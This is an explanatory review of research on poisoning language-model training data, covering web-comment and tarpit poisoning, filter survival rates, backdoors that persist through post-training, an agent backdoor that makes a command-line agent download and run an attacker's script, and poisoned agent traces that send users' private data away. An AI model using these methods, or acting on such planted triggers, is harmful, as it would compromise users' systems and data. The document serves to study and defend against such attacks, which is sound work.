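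On the other hand, the estimate makes posting look easier than it is. A page that shows comments may have stopped accepting them, or may accept them only from registered users. In a separate scan, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, about 23%, appeared to have a form that anyone could use without an account. To find 6,300 pages of that kind, the attacker would have to look through about 820,000. (The two scans are hard to reconcile. The second found more pages with comments in 100 archive files than the first found pages of any kind in 200, so the team must have sampled or counted differently.)

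Spam protection could lower the success rate much further, but HALFLIFE doesn't measure its effect. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harming anyone. They tested posting on their own installations of WordPress, the platform behind 85% of the pages with comments, with anonymous comments switched on. An archived page usually doesn't show whether the site has a spam filter or a moderator who approves comments by hand, so the estimate in effect assumes that it has neither. The estimate also ignores timing. Every page in the sample was already archived, but an attacker's comment has to be online when the crawler next visits, and the crawler may not return.

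The target of 250 documents doesn't fit comments very well either, because a comment of 37.5 words has about 50 tokens, far fewer than the documents that Souly and colleagues planted. The smallest dose that Graf and colleagues tested in their own training experiments was 0.001% of the tokens. For their largest model, trained on about 52 billion tokens, that is 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments in the final dataset. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would need nearly 8 million attempts, or about 260,000 comments on pages that accept them. A smaller dose might also work.

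The wording of a comment seems to matter less than the page it is on. Of the captured pages, 7.2% passed the filters with their original comments, and 5.5% passed after the researchers substituted poisoned ones. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived. Survival didn't improve significantly, probably because a short comment has little effect on a whole page's score.

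Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3's documents. To reach that 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows comments, so the comparison shows how much data is exposed, not how much a realistic attack would poison.

All the filtering rates come from one open pipeline designed for English text. AI companies may crawl different pages, crawl them more often and filter them in ways they don't publish. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested public pipelines and found that one kept more than 70 times as many raw Common Crawl pages as another. An estimate for a private pipeline could therefore be too high or too low by a large factor.

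### Advertisements and rewriting

Text planted through ads may not reach a crawl's archive, even though advertising looks like an easier way to place text on other people's pages. An ad network will put an advertiser's content on thousands of sites without asking each owner, but Graf and colleagues found no text ads in about a million ad units on 330,567 archived pages. Almost 93% of the units were empty placeholders. An ad network fills these by running an auction when a reader opens the page, and Common Crawl never runs the script that starts the auction.

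Even a crawler that runs scripts wouldn't help the attacker much. The study reloaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser, and most of the ad slots filled. But 76% of the units were now separate frames, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the surrounding page for security. About 6% contained readable text, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles, which a site owner publishes as part of the page. Those would probably reach the crawler, but the attacker would have to persuade or pay each owner.

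Rewriting can remove poison that has passed every filter. Graf and colleagues took pages that had survived Dolma 3's filters, inserted four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | What had to survive | Pages | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 257 | 1.2% |
| Earlier text repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
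| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived on 70% of pages, usually without the trigger. Training on the rewritten pages might still make a model more willing to give such answers, but most of the pages would no longer link that behaviour to the trigger.

Rewriting therefore works well against the kind of backdoor used in the 250-document result but poorly against false claims in ordinary prose, because a good paraphrase preserves those claims. It also protects only the data the developer rewrites. Graf and colleagues tested one model and one prompt, so other rewriting methods may keep more or less of the poison.

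### Poison that people have already put on the web

Some website owners are deliberately serving bad data to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on one such campaign, Poison Fountain, when it launched in January. Its organisers say they want to damage machine intelligence, which they see as a threat to the human species. They ask site owners to hide links to a constant supply of poisoned data, including code with logic errors. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore noted that it was not yet clear how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could filter the material out.

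These site owners have far more control than someone who posts comments. They decide what their pages contain, so HALFLIFE's first factor is 1. They can also configure their servers to send Poison Fountain's output only to crawlers, so human visitors see the normal site.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* traced the output of Poison Fountain and of two crawler tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, fills its pages with text from a Markov generator, which picks each word according to what followed the preceding words in a sample text. The result reads normally for a phrase or two but makes no sense beyond that. Iocaine's pages consist mostly of titles, metadata and links. When the researchers crawled their own copy of Iocaine, they still had 5,053 addresses left to visit after 1,500 requests. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste a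 crawler's time and bandwidth, and any effect on a model is a side benefit for the operator.

Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request. The researchers collected 2,000 of these in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. Of those 322, 68% contained false facts, broken logic, or nonexistent or misused programming functions.

They then searched Common Crawl for eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such content. Between January and June 2026, the crawler had stored 564 distinct documents from three of them. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit that a blogger had built, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five addresses contributed nothing, for reasons that included a block on AI crawlers and text that appeared only after a script ran. The tools' own developers ran all three captured sites, and Common Crawl had no record of the one independent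 Poison Fountain site on the list. The 564 documents show that a major crawler will store this material, but they are poor evidence that the campaign has spread.

### How the filters treated it

The researchers then rebuilt the pipelines behind FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, three public text datasets made from Common Crawl. The table gives the share of documents that survived each pipeline.

| Content | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
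|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Of the ordinary web pages that passed the language filter, 33% survived FineWeb and 47% survived C4. Poison Fountain text survived FineWeb less often than these pages and C4 about as often. Its survival rate appears higher than that of ordinary web pages when pages in all languages are counted, largely because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English.

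FineWeb removed Poison Fountain text almost entirely because of its formatting, not its errors. Most of the text looks like technical documentation, and a single formatting rule accounted for 97% of all removals. The same rule removed genuine documentation even more often. Formatting also explains why 69% of the blogger's tarpit survived FineWeb, about ten times the rate for Nepenthes. When the researchers rebuilt the tarpit's page layout with their own nonsense text, 92% of the pages got through. A small change to the layout cut that to 16%, and another cut it to zero.

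For code, the study used the pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open programming model. It let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub. Errors were about as common in the code that passed as in the code that went in. But StarCoder2 takes its data from public repositories, not from web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one. A tool for this exists, but the study doesn't measure how much code has reached GitHub this way.

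The filters were no better at detecting poison that researchers had already shown to work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested three published attacks, aimed at a film-review classifier, a code-completion model and a chatbot's safety training. It compared each poisoned document with its clean original. Across all filters and pipelines, the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned version survived more often. In one attack, the poison replaced short refusals with longer, fluent answers, which a length rule is more likely to accept.

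At least one tarpit page has reached a released training set. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two crawls and found a single page from the Nepenthes tarpit, with a timestamp that matched the Common Crawl record to the second. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls. The rebuilt pipeline kept 3% of archived Nepenthes pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to survive. This agreement is a useful check on the study's other survival rates, at least for FineWeb.

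One page of nonsense among 443 million documents almost certainly had no noticeable effect on any model. The researchers didn't train a model on the tools' output, so they have no direct evidence about the effect of larger amounts. There is some reason to expect a weak effect, because a backdoor attack shows the model the same trigger followed by the same behaviour hundreds of times, whereas every error that the reviewers confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared only once in the 2,000 documents. A model would get no repeated falsehood to learn. The output could still lower a model's general quality, but in Halder and colleagues' experiments such damage depended on the poisoned share of the data. A few hundred documents are a negligible share of any web-scale training set.

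### Does filtering only add to the attacker's workload?

Even a strict filter may not stop someone who can simply post more. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, a paper mainly about the cost of removing backdoors from image classifiers, make this argument in an appendix. If a filter removes a share *p* of the poison and the attacker needs *n* documents to get through, the attacker has to submit

$$N = \frac{n}{1-p}$$

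For *n* = 250, a filter that removes 99% of the poison raises the number the attacker has to place to 25,000. They call this a "constant-factor tax" and don't consider even 25,000 a barrier at web scale. The same formula applies to HALFLIFE, whose filters remove 94.5% of the captured pages, so the attacker has to place about 18 times as many comments.

The argument relies on two assumptions: that an extra document costs almost nothing, and that the filter treats each document more or less independently. Rate limits challenge the first. If something caps the attacker at *M* documents, the filter wins whenever

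$$p > 1 - \frac{n}{M}$$

If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents and the attacker can place 10,000, it survives a filter that removes 90% of them but not, on average, one that removes 98%. If the attacker can place only 1,000, a filter that removes just over 75% is enough to stop the attack on average. A filter therefore has to catch almost all the poison only when the attacker can supply far more than the attack needs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that filters need near-perfect recall because attacks need so little poison, but its own attack used 0.1% of the training tokens, which for a large model is already more text than most outsiders could plant.

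Limiting comments on each site wouldn't restrict an attacker much, because they can post one comment on each of thousands of sites. A platform that serves many sites could more easily notice the pattern. Graf and colleagues suggest that WordPress's large share of pages with comments makes such detection practical, and recommend rate limits, accounts for commenters and tools that flag repetitive posts. They didn't test how much any of these measures would reduce an attack.

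Deduplication challenges the second assumption. It reduces ten thousand exact copies of a document to one, so an attacker gains nothing by sending more copies. The blogger's tarpit reused a small stock of pages under many addresses, and its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. But attackers can easily vary their text. Nepenthes and Poison Fountain lost only 16 of their 525 captures as duplicates, and a language model can reword a comment thousands of times.

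Comments also avoid most deduplication because the page around each one is different. Document-level deduplication made no difference to survival in Graf and colleagues' test. Olmo 3's pipeline also has a step that removes repeated passages, which might catch identical comments if they are long enough, but Graf and colleagues didn't report testing it.

Filters based on format break the independence assumption more seriously. FineWeb's extraction program found no main text on 1,999 of 2,000 Iocaine pages, so an Iocaine operator could publish a hundred times as many pages and still get almost nothing through. If the operator changed the layout, most pages of similar nonsense might pass. The removal rate *p* therefore depends on the pages' format as well as the filter, and an attacker may do better to change the format than to publish more pages. The attacker can test drafts in advance if the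 pipeline is open, but if it is private, they may publish 25,000 documents that all fail for the same reason and never find out.

Developers can also filter documents by provenance, or where they came from. Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) that companies should check the sources of their data as manufacturers check their suppliers. Excluding a source removes all of its poison, however much the attacker adds. *TARE* similarly concedes that poison concentrated in a part of the data with a known origin is easy to locate.

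Graf and colleagues propose several checks of this kind. A developer could strip comments before extracting the text, give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare successive crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. Stripping comments reliably would bring the chance of capture close to zero, but the developer would lose genuine discussion along with the poison. If 3.4% of pages have comments and 23% of those have open forms, dropping every page with an open form would remove under 1% of the crawl. No one has yet published a test of any of these checks.

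Provenance helps less when the site owner is the attacker, because a reputable site can suddenly start serving poison to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* suggests watching online communities for disclosed addresses, which is how its researchers found their three sites. But a blocklist made that way would have missed most of the material. The developer of Iocaine runs two other sites that no post in the study's data had disclosed, and Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct generated documents from them, 88.5% of all the tool output the researchers found.

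For undisclosed sources, the developer has to check the content itself, which is harder to automate. Looking for nonexistent software packages doesn't work, because Poison Fountain's code had fewer unresolved imports than a standard collection of real code. The researchers also gave six language models the same instructions as their human reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the reviewers scored 0.92 with one another. The researchers didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better, but running one over billions of documents would be expensive.

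## Does a pretraining attack survive later training and work in the deployed model?

Poison that gets past the filters affects the base model, which is the model at the end of pretraining. Souly and colleagues tested their 250 documents on models at that stage, but few people use a base model directly. The developer first trains it on clean examples of conversations, refusals and, for an agent, tool use, which may weaken the planted behaviour. Even with enough poisoned documents, a backdoor works in the deployed model only if it survives this training and someone or something puts its trigger in the model's input.

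### Which behaviours outlast clean post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, then measured which effects remained after clean post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety, then preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

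The attacker in this threat model knows nothing about the post-training. The poisoned documents imitated conversations in the formats of five well-known chat models, and none of these formats matched the one the researchers later used. Each poisoned model learned one of four behaviours.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | Possible use | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Stopping a model from using certain web pages | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
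| Repeating its own prompt | Yes | Stealing confidential instructions | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Getting help with crimes | No measurable effect |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Advertising or misinformation | Survived |

Without the trigger, models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as normally as clean ones, so routine testing would probably miss it. The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only for this backdoor. Poisoning 0.01% of the pretraining data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and 0.001% (a million tokens) still had a clear effect after post-training.

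People can often extract a model's prompt with cleverly worded questions and no poisoning, so the prompt-stealing backdoor helps an attacker only to the extent that it works better than those questions. It was more effective than such questions on models with more than a billion parameters, but less effective on the smallest model.

According to the published version of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the harmful-answer backdoor failed because the models had never reliably learned it. They couldn't yet give coherent answers to harmful requests, and often produced broken text when the trigger was present. The preprint had concluded that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but the experiment is no evidence that safety training removes backdoors. As Zhang and colleagues note, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that later safety training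 mostly failed to remove them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider could supply as much as 0.27% of the training data through Wikipedia alone. That figure depends on their misreading of the 6.5% estimate and on Wikipedia making up 4.3% of the data. Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of the newer dataset that Graf and colleagues examined, so the same calculation gives about 0.004% for that dataset.

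### How much of a brand preference remains

A planted preference has no trigger, so it has to survive post-training on how to answer ordinary questions. Graf and colleagues tested this with text that an attacker could post as comments. For each of three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that all favoured the same company. They used 40 from each set as poison and kept 20 for testing.

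They trained models of five sizes on clean web text mixed with this poison, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples. To score a model, they compared the probability it assigned to an answer that favoured the attacker's company with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the model's preference for the attacker's company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

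| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.001% poison | Fine-tuned, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning and the largest kept about 14%. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in poison raised the remaining effect only from 2.3 points to 2.6. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences this small could be chance.

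The poisoned text that looked most natural had the least lasting effect. The figures in the table come from texts that labelled the two speakers as user and assistant, and a filter could easily find such texts. When the researchers removed all labels, so that the text read like an ordinary comment, the effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter base model was still 18.2 points, but there was no measurable effect after fine-tuning (−0.3).

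Fine-tuning may have erased less of the preference than it appears from these figures. The researchers tested each base model in the same format as its poison, but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format. A model that had learned the preference only in the poison's format would have shown a smaller effect in the chat format, even if fine-tuning had left the preference intact. This makes little difference to the attacker, because ordinary users only see the chat format.

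### A backdoor that makes an agent run commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues planted a behaviour that could do far more damage than a brand preference. When the trigger appears, a command-line AI agent issues a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one planted behaviour can serve many purposes after the model is deployed.

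They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. As in the work of Zhang and colleagues, a poison rate of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens. They then turned the models into agents with clean post-training. This began with about 150,000 supervised examples, many of them command-line tasks, followed by preference training for safety and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

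The attacker could write the poison as demonstrations or declarations. Demonstrations are invented transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Declarations are documents such as forum answers, change logs and manual pages that state the link between trigger and command as a technical fact. A language model wrote the documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles, so that they had almost nothing in common except the link.

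Declarations worked much better. The researchers suggest that clean post-training easily replaces a learned way of responding but doesn't contradict a declared fact. Declarations are also harder to filter out because they lack the markings of a chat transcript.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string that never appears in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might well type. The table gives the results for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

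| Parameters | Natural trigger: prompts with a success in 32 tries | Natural trigger: success per try | Rare string: prompts with a success in 32 tries | Rare string: success per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With demonstrations, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once on 3.2% of prompts with the natural trigger and on essentially none with the rare string.

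Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But those figures come from repeating the same prompt 32 times, which differs from encountering the trigger in 32 different tasks. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance per try, about 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. The single-try rate is therefore the better estimate for an attacker whose trigger appears in many different tasks. That rate is one success in about 55 encounters for the rare string and one in two for the natural trigger.

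Results also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed, and an attacker gets only one run and can't choose its seed. With the natural trigger, the 32-try rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Post-training made this backdoor usable. With the natural trigger, the largest model's 32-try rate was 30.2% after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the agent's conversation format. The rate rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, and never issued the command in response to a standard set of command-line requests that didn't contain a trigger.

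The large gap between the two triggers may partly reflect the tasks. The rare string appeared alongside unrelated chores such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any request to download or install something. The natural trigger appeared in requests to set up machines, where downloading and running a script is a much more ordinary response. In one published example, the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script. The tests without a trigger didn't include setup requests with other file paths, so they don't show how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name.

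### How little poison still works

Hu and colleagues repeated the rare-string attack on the 4-billion-parameter model with less poison, in one training run at each rate.

| Poison rate (by tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts with a success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
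| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 20.0% comes from the best of the three runs at 0.1%; the worst reached 3.8%. The slightly better result with less poison is probably noise, because there was only one run at each lower rate. But the backdoor survived even at the lowest rate, where the model issued the command on 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger and on none of the same prompts without it. A success rate of 0.07% per try is roughly one success in 1,400 tries.

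At 4 billion parameters, the researchers tested the natural trigger, which gave the 92.7% result, with only two amounts of poisoned data, about 500,000 documents and 250. The 250 documents had no effect, so the minimum for a working attack could be anywhere between those numbers. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents produced the command on 0.2% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and on none after reinforcement learning.

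None of the attacks with 250 documents worked at any model size. This doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because the documents here averaged around 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study. The 250 documents therefore contain about an eighth as many tokens as the earlier poison, while the 2,500 documents at the lowest rate in the table contain slightly more than it did. A similar amount of poisoned text can thus make a base model write gibberish reliably, but make a finished agent run a command only very occasionally.

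### Why the two 2026 studies disagree about model size

Larger models retained less of the brand preference in the experiments of Graf and colleagues, but were more likely to run the malicious command in those of Hu and colleagues. The amount of poison doesn't explain this difference. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text at the same poison rate, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest one and still retained less of the preference. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 million poisoned tokens for every model size.

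The behaviours are probably part of the explanation. Fine-tuning on chat examples changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about brands. A larger model may learn more from the same examples and so move further from the poisoned behaviour. The agent backdoor depends on a trigger that the clean examples never contain, so they don't train the model to respond differently to it. The command-line examples also teach the model the skill the backdoor uses.

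The measurements also favour different model sizes. Graf and colleagues only compared the likelihood of two ready-made answers, and even a tiny model can show an effect on that measure. Hu and colleagues required the agent to write out a complete command with the right address. A small model may have learned the link between trigger and command but be unable to reproduce the command. If so, some of the rise with size reflects general ability.

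The design of the poison also matters, though it probably doesn't explain the opposite trends. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies many thousands of times, while Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of varied documents. Repetition may have taught the models particular sentences more than a general preference. But when Hu and colleagues used demonstrations, which are more like the question-and-answer poison, success with the natural trigger still rose with model size, from zero at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.2% at 4 billion.

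These explanations remain guesses until someone plants both behaviours in the same models. The model sizes in the two studies also overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that planted preferences survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with no clear effect of size. So a developer can't assume that later training will remove a planted preference from a large model, and the rise that Hu and colleagues found is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

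Commercial post-training also uses far more data and reinforcement learning than any of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain at the end. This would measure persistence directly in the models people use.

### Poison that doesn't contain the planted behaviour

In the attacks above, a defender who knew the trigger could search the training data for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed that this search can fail. They used what they call indirect data poisoning to make models link a secret prompt to a secret response, although the pair never appeared in the training data.

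The attack adapts the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues used on images, so that training on the poisoned texts changes the model in much the same way as training on the secret itself would. Words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted slightly, so the method improves a set of probabilities over all possible tokens at each position, step by step, and then draws the actual tokens from them.

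This method is for a dataset owner who wants to know whether someone has trained a model on the dataset. The owner publishes the poisoned dataset, later gives the secret prompt to a suspect model, and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. If the model wasn't trained on the dataset, a randomly chosen token has a 20 in 49,136 chance (about 0.04%) of being among them, so a few matches are strong evidence that it was. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of getting so many matches by chance was about 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>.

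Top-20 accuracy is a much easier standard than an attacker would need to meet, because a token can be among the 20 most likely and still almost never appear in the output. In one set of tests with a poison rate of 0.003%, top-20 accuracy was 20% for a model with 135 million parameters, 80% at 360 million and 100% at 1.4 billion.

Further training on a billion clean tokens didn't reduce these figures. But that text came from the same collection as the pretraining data, so the test is weak evidence about whether the secret would survive chat, safety or agent training. The number of poisoned tokens again seemed to matter more than their share of the training data. When Bouaziz and colleagues doubled the 360-million-parameter model's training data without adding poison, accuracy on one secret stayed at 25%. With four times the data, it was 20%.

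The method requires much more of an attacker than writing a false manual page does. To calculate the gradients, the attacker needs a cleanly trained model similar to the victim's. They also need to know that the victim's model is a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it uses. In the preprint, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) had also assumed that the attacker knows the victim's architecture.

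The attacker did not need all of this knowledge. Poison made with a model of one size worked on models of other sizes, and poison made with larger models worked better. When the victim used a different tokenizer, Bouaziz and colleagues still measured an average top-20 accuracy of 59%, in two training runs with five secrets. Since many developers publish their tokenizers and some publish whole models, a skilled attacker could often get what the method requires.

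Getting the poison into the dataset would be harder. The poisoned texts are jumbles of words, and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. The researchers did not try to disguise the texts, so versions that are harder to detect may be possible. For now, filtering would probably remove an outsider's indirect poison, but a dataset's owner can add it directly.

### How the trigger reaches the deployed model

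The trigger is easiest to deliver when the attacker is also the user. Someone who wants a chatbot's hidden instructions or its help with a crime can type the trigger themselves, and can try it on several products to find which models learned the backdoor. The secret prompts in *Winter Soldier* are practical only in this case, because each is a string of 256 random tokens that nobody would enter by accident.

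If the victim is another user, the attacker has to place the trigger in something the model will read. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a publisher who puts the gibberish trigger on its own web pages, so that a chatbot can't give a useful answer from them. This is easy because the publisher controls the pages, but getting a trigger into a stranger's working environment is harder.

Hu and colleagues simulated that case by placing the rare string inside other text, such as a support ticket, a chat message or part of a log, and adding that text to a task. The 10.5% result for the largest model comes from this test. When they instead inserted the string at a random point in the user's request, the figure was 12.5%, so its position made little difference. The researchers put the string there themselves, so neither figure accounts for how likely an attacker's text is to reach the agent.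 An attacker who can get text in front of an agent could also, without poisoning any data, try prompt injection, which means writing instructions into that text and hoping the agent follows them.

A natural trigger avoids this problem because the victim supplies it. The largest model responded almost equally often to file paths from the poison and to new ones with the same company name (92.2% and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning), so the attacker doesn't have to guess a target's exact folders. But before the model is trained, the attacker has to choose a string that the intended victims will use and few other people will. A common string would set off the backdoor for many users, and one of them might report it. All the paths in the experiment were invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often real requests contain such a path.

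An attack on an agent can still fail after the trigger has worked. Hu and colleagues counted a success whenever the malicious command appeared in the model's output, and didn't run the commands. Another language model judged that, in a sample of these commands, 98.5% of those produced with the natural trigger and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string would have downloaded and run the script if pasted into a terminal. A deployed agent may work in a sandbox that can't reach the attacker's server, or may need its user's approval before running anything from the internet.

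## Who can tamper with fine-tuning data, human feedback and downloaded models?

Clean post-training weakened many of the behaviours that researchers planted during pretraining. An attacker who can write to the post-training data avoids much of that problem. Post-training datasets are also far smaller than pretraining datasets, so a few hundred examples can make up a noticeable share. But fewer people can write to them. Anyone can publish a web page, whereas a fine-tuning example usually comes from someone the developer pays, a user with an account, or a publisher whose dataset the developer has chosen.

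### People who write and rate examples

A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples controls both the request and the answer, so they can pair any trigger with any behaviour. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration with instruction-tuning data, the requests and answers that teach a model to follow instructions. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a politician's name appeared in the input, the 2023 attack shifted the sentiment of the model's output or turned it into nonsense. As few as 100 poisoned examples were enough, and one person could write that many.

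The main check on a contractor is someone else reading their work. If a reviewer reads a random tenth of it, the chance that they see none of 100 poisoned examples is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.003%. Even a light review would almost certainly include some poisoned examples, so the attack depends on whether the reviewer notices anything odd about them. A reviewer would notice gibberish but might miss a slightly unfair answer about a politician.

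Annotators who rate answers usually have less control, because they pick the better of two answers that a model wrote. In the common method, their choices train a reward model to score answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Poisoned choices have to change the reward model before they can affect the language model. A backdoor also needs the trigger in the prompt, so the attacker has to be an annotator who both writes prompts and rates answers.

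Rando and Tramèr (2023) used preference data to plant a backdoor that would make a model answer any harmful request. Clarke and colleagues report that this failed when the attacker poisoned less than about 5% of the data, which would be 5,000 comparisons in a set of 100,000. If 50 annotators shared the work equally, each would supply 2%, so three of them would have to collude. Asking several people to rate each pair makes the attack harder still, because honest annotators can outvote a dishonest one.

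An employee with permission to edit the finished dataset faces fewer obstacles, because they can alter or delete other people's examples after reviewers have approved them. The relevant checks are the access controls and change records that Cinà and colleagues recommend. But someone with that much access may also be able to reach the training code or the model's weights, which offer more direct ways to do damage.

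### Users whose conversations become training data

When a developer trains on conversations or ratings, every user has some write access to the training data. Users control their own messages and ratings but influence the model's replies only indirectly, so it is hard for them to plant a behaviour by example. Ratings are a more direct route, but if the 5% threshold for preference data holds here too, an attacker would need to supply 50,000 of every million ratings. They could open many accounts to do this, but the developer could look for those accounts.

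In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that user-submitted text can also reach a safety classifier's training data. They tested this on an open model, not a production system.

Users can't see which conversations the developer keeps, so they can't work out how likely their poison is to be included. Graf and colleagues could estimate this for web comments because Common Crawl and one set of filters are public. For chat logs, only the developer has the data to make a similar estimate.

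### Publishers of open datasets

Anyone can upload a dataset to a public repository. An attacker who does so controls every example but has to persuade developers to use it. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025, revised 2026), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues fine-tuned AI agents under three threat models. The attacker could supply poisoned data, publish a backdoored model that the developer then fine-tunes, or plant text where the developer's own agents will record it. In each case, the planted behaviour was to send a user's private data to the attacker's server.

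Developers fine-tune agents on traces, which record what an agent saw and did at each step. To test poisoned data, the researchers added malicious examples to clean ones from two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline by calling software tools, and the researchers used about 4,000 clean examples from the shop. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on websites, and they used about 45,000 clean examples.

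| Setting | Poisoned examples | Relative to clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Shop | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Shop | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Web | 225 | 0.5% | just above zero |
| Web | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The jump between 80 and 100 examples is so steep that chance differences between training runs may explain part of it. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The choice of trigger mattered more than model size. On the web tasks, with poison equal to 5% of the clean data, a trigger made of ordinary words worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random characters worked 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues, who poisoned pretraining data, also found that rare strings made worse triggers.

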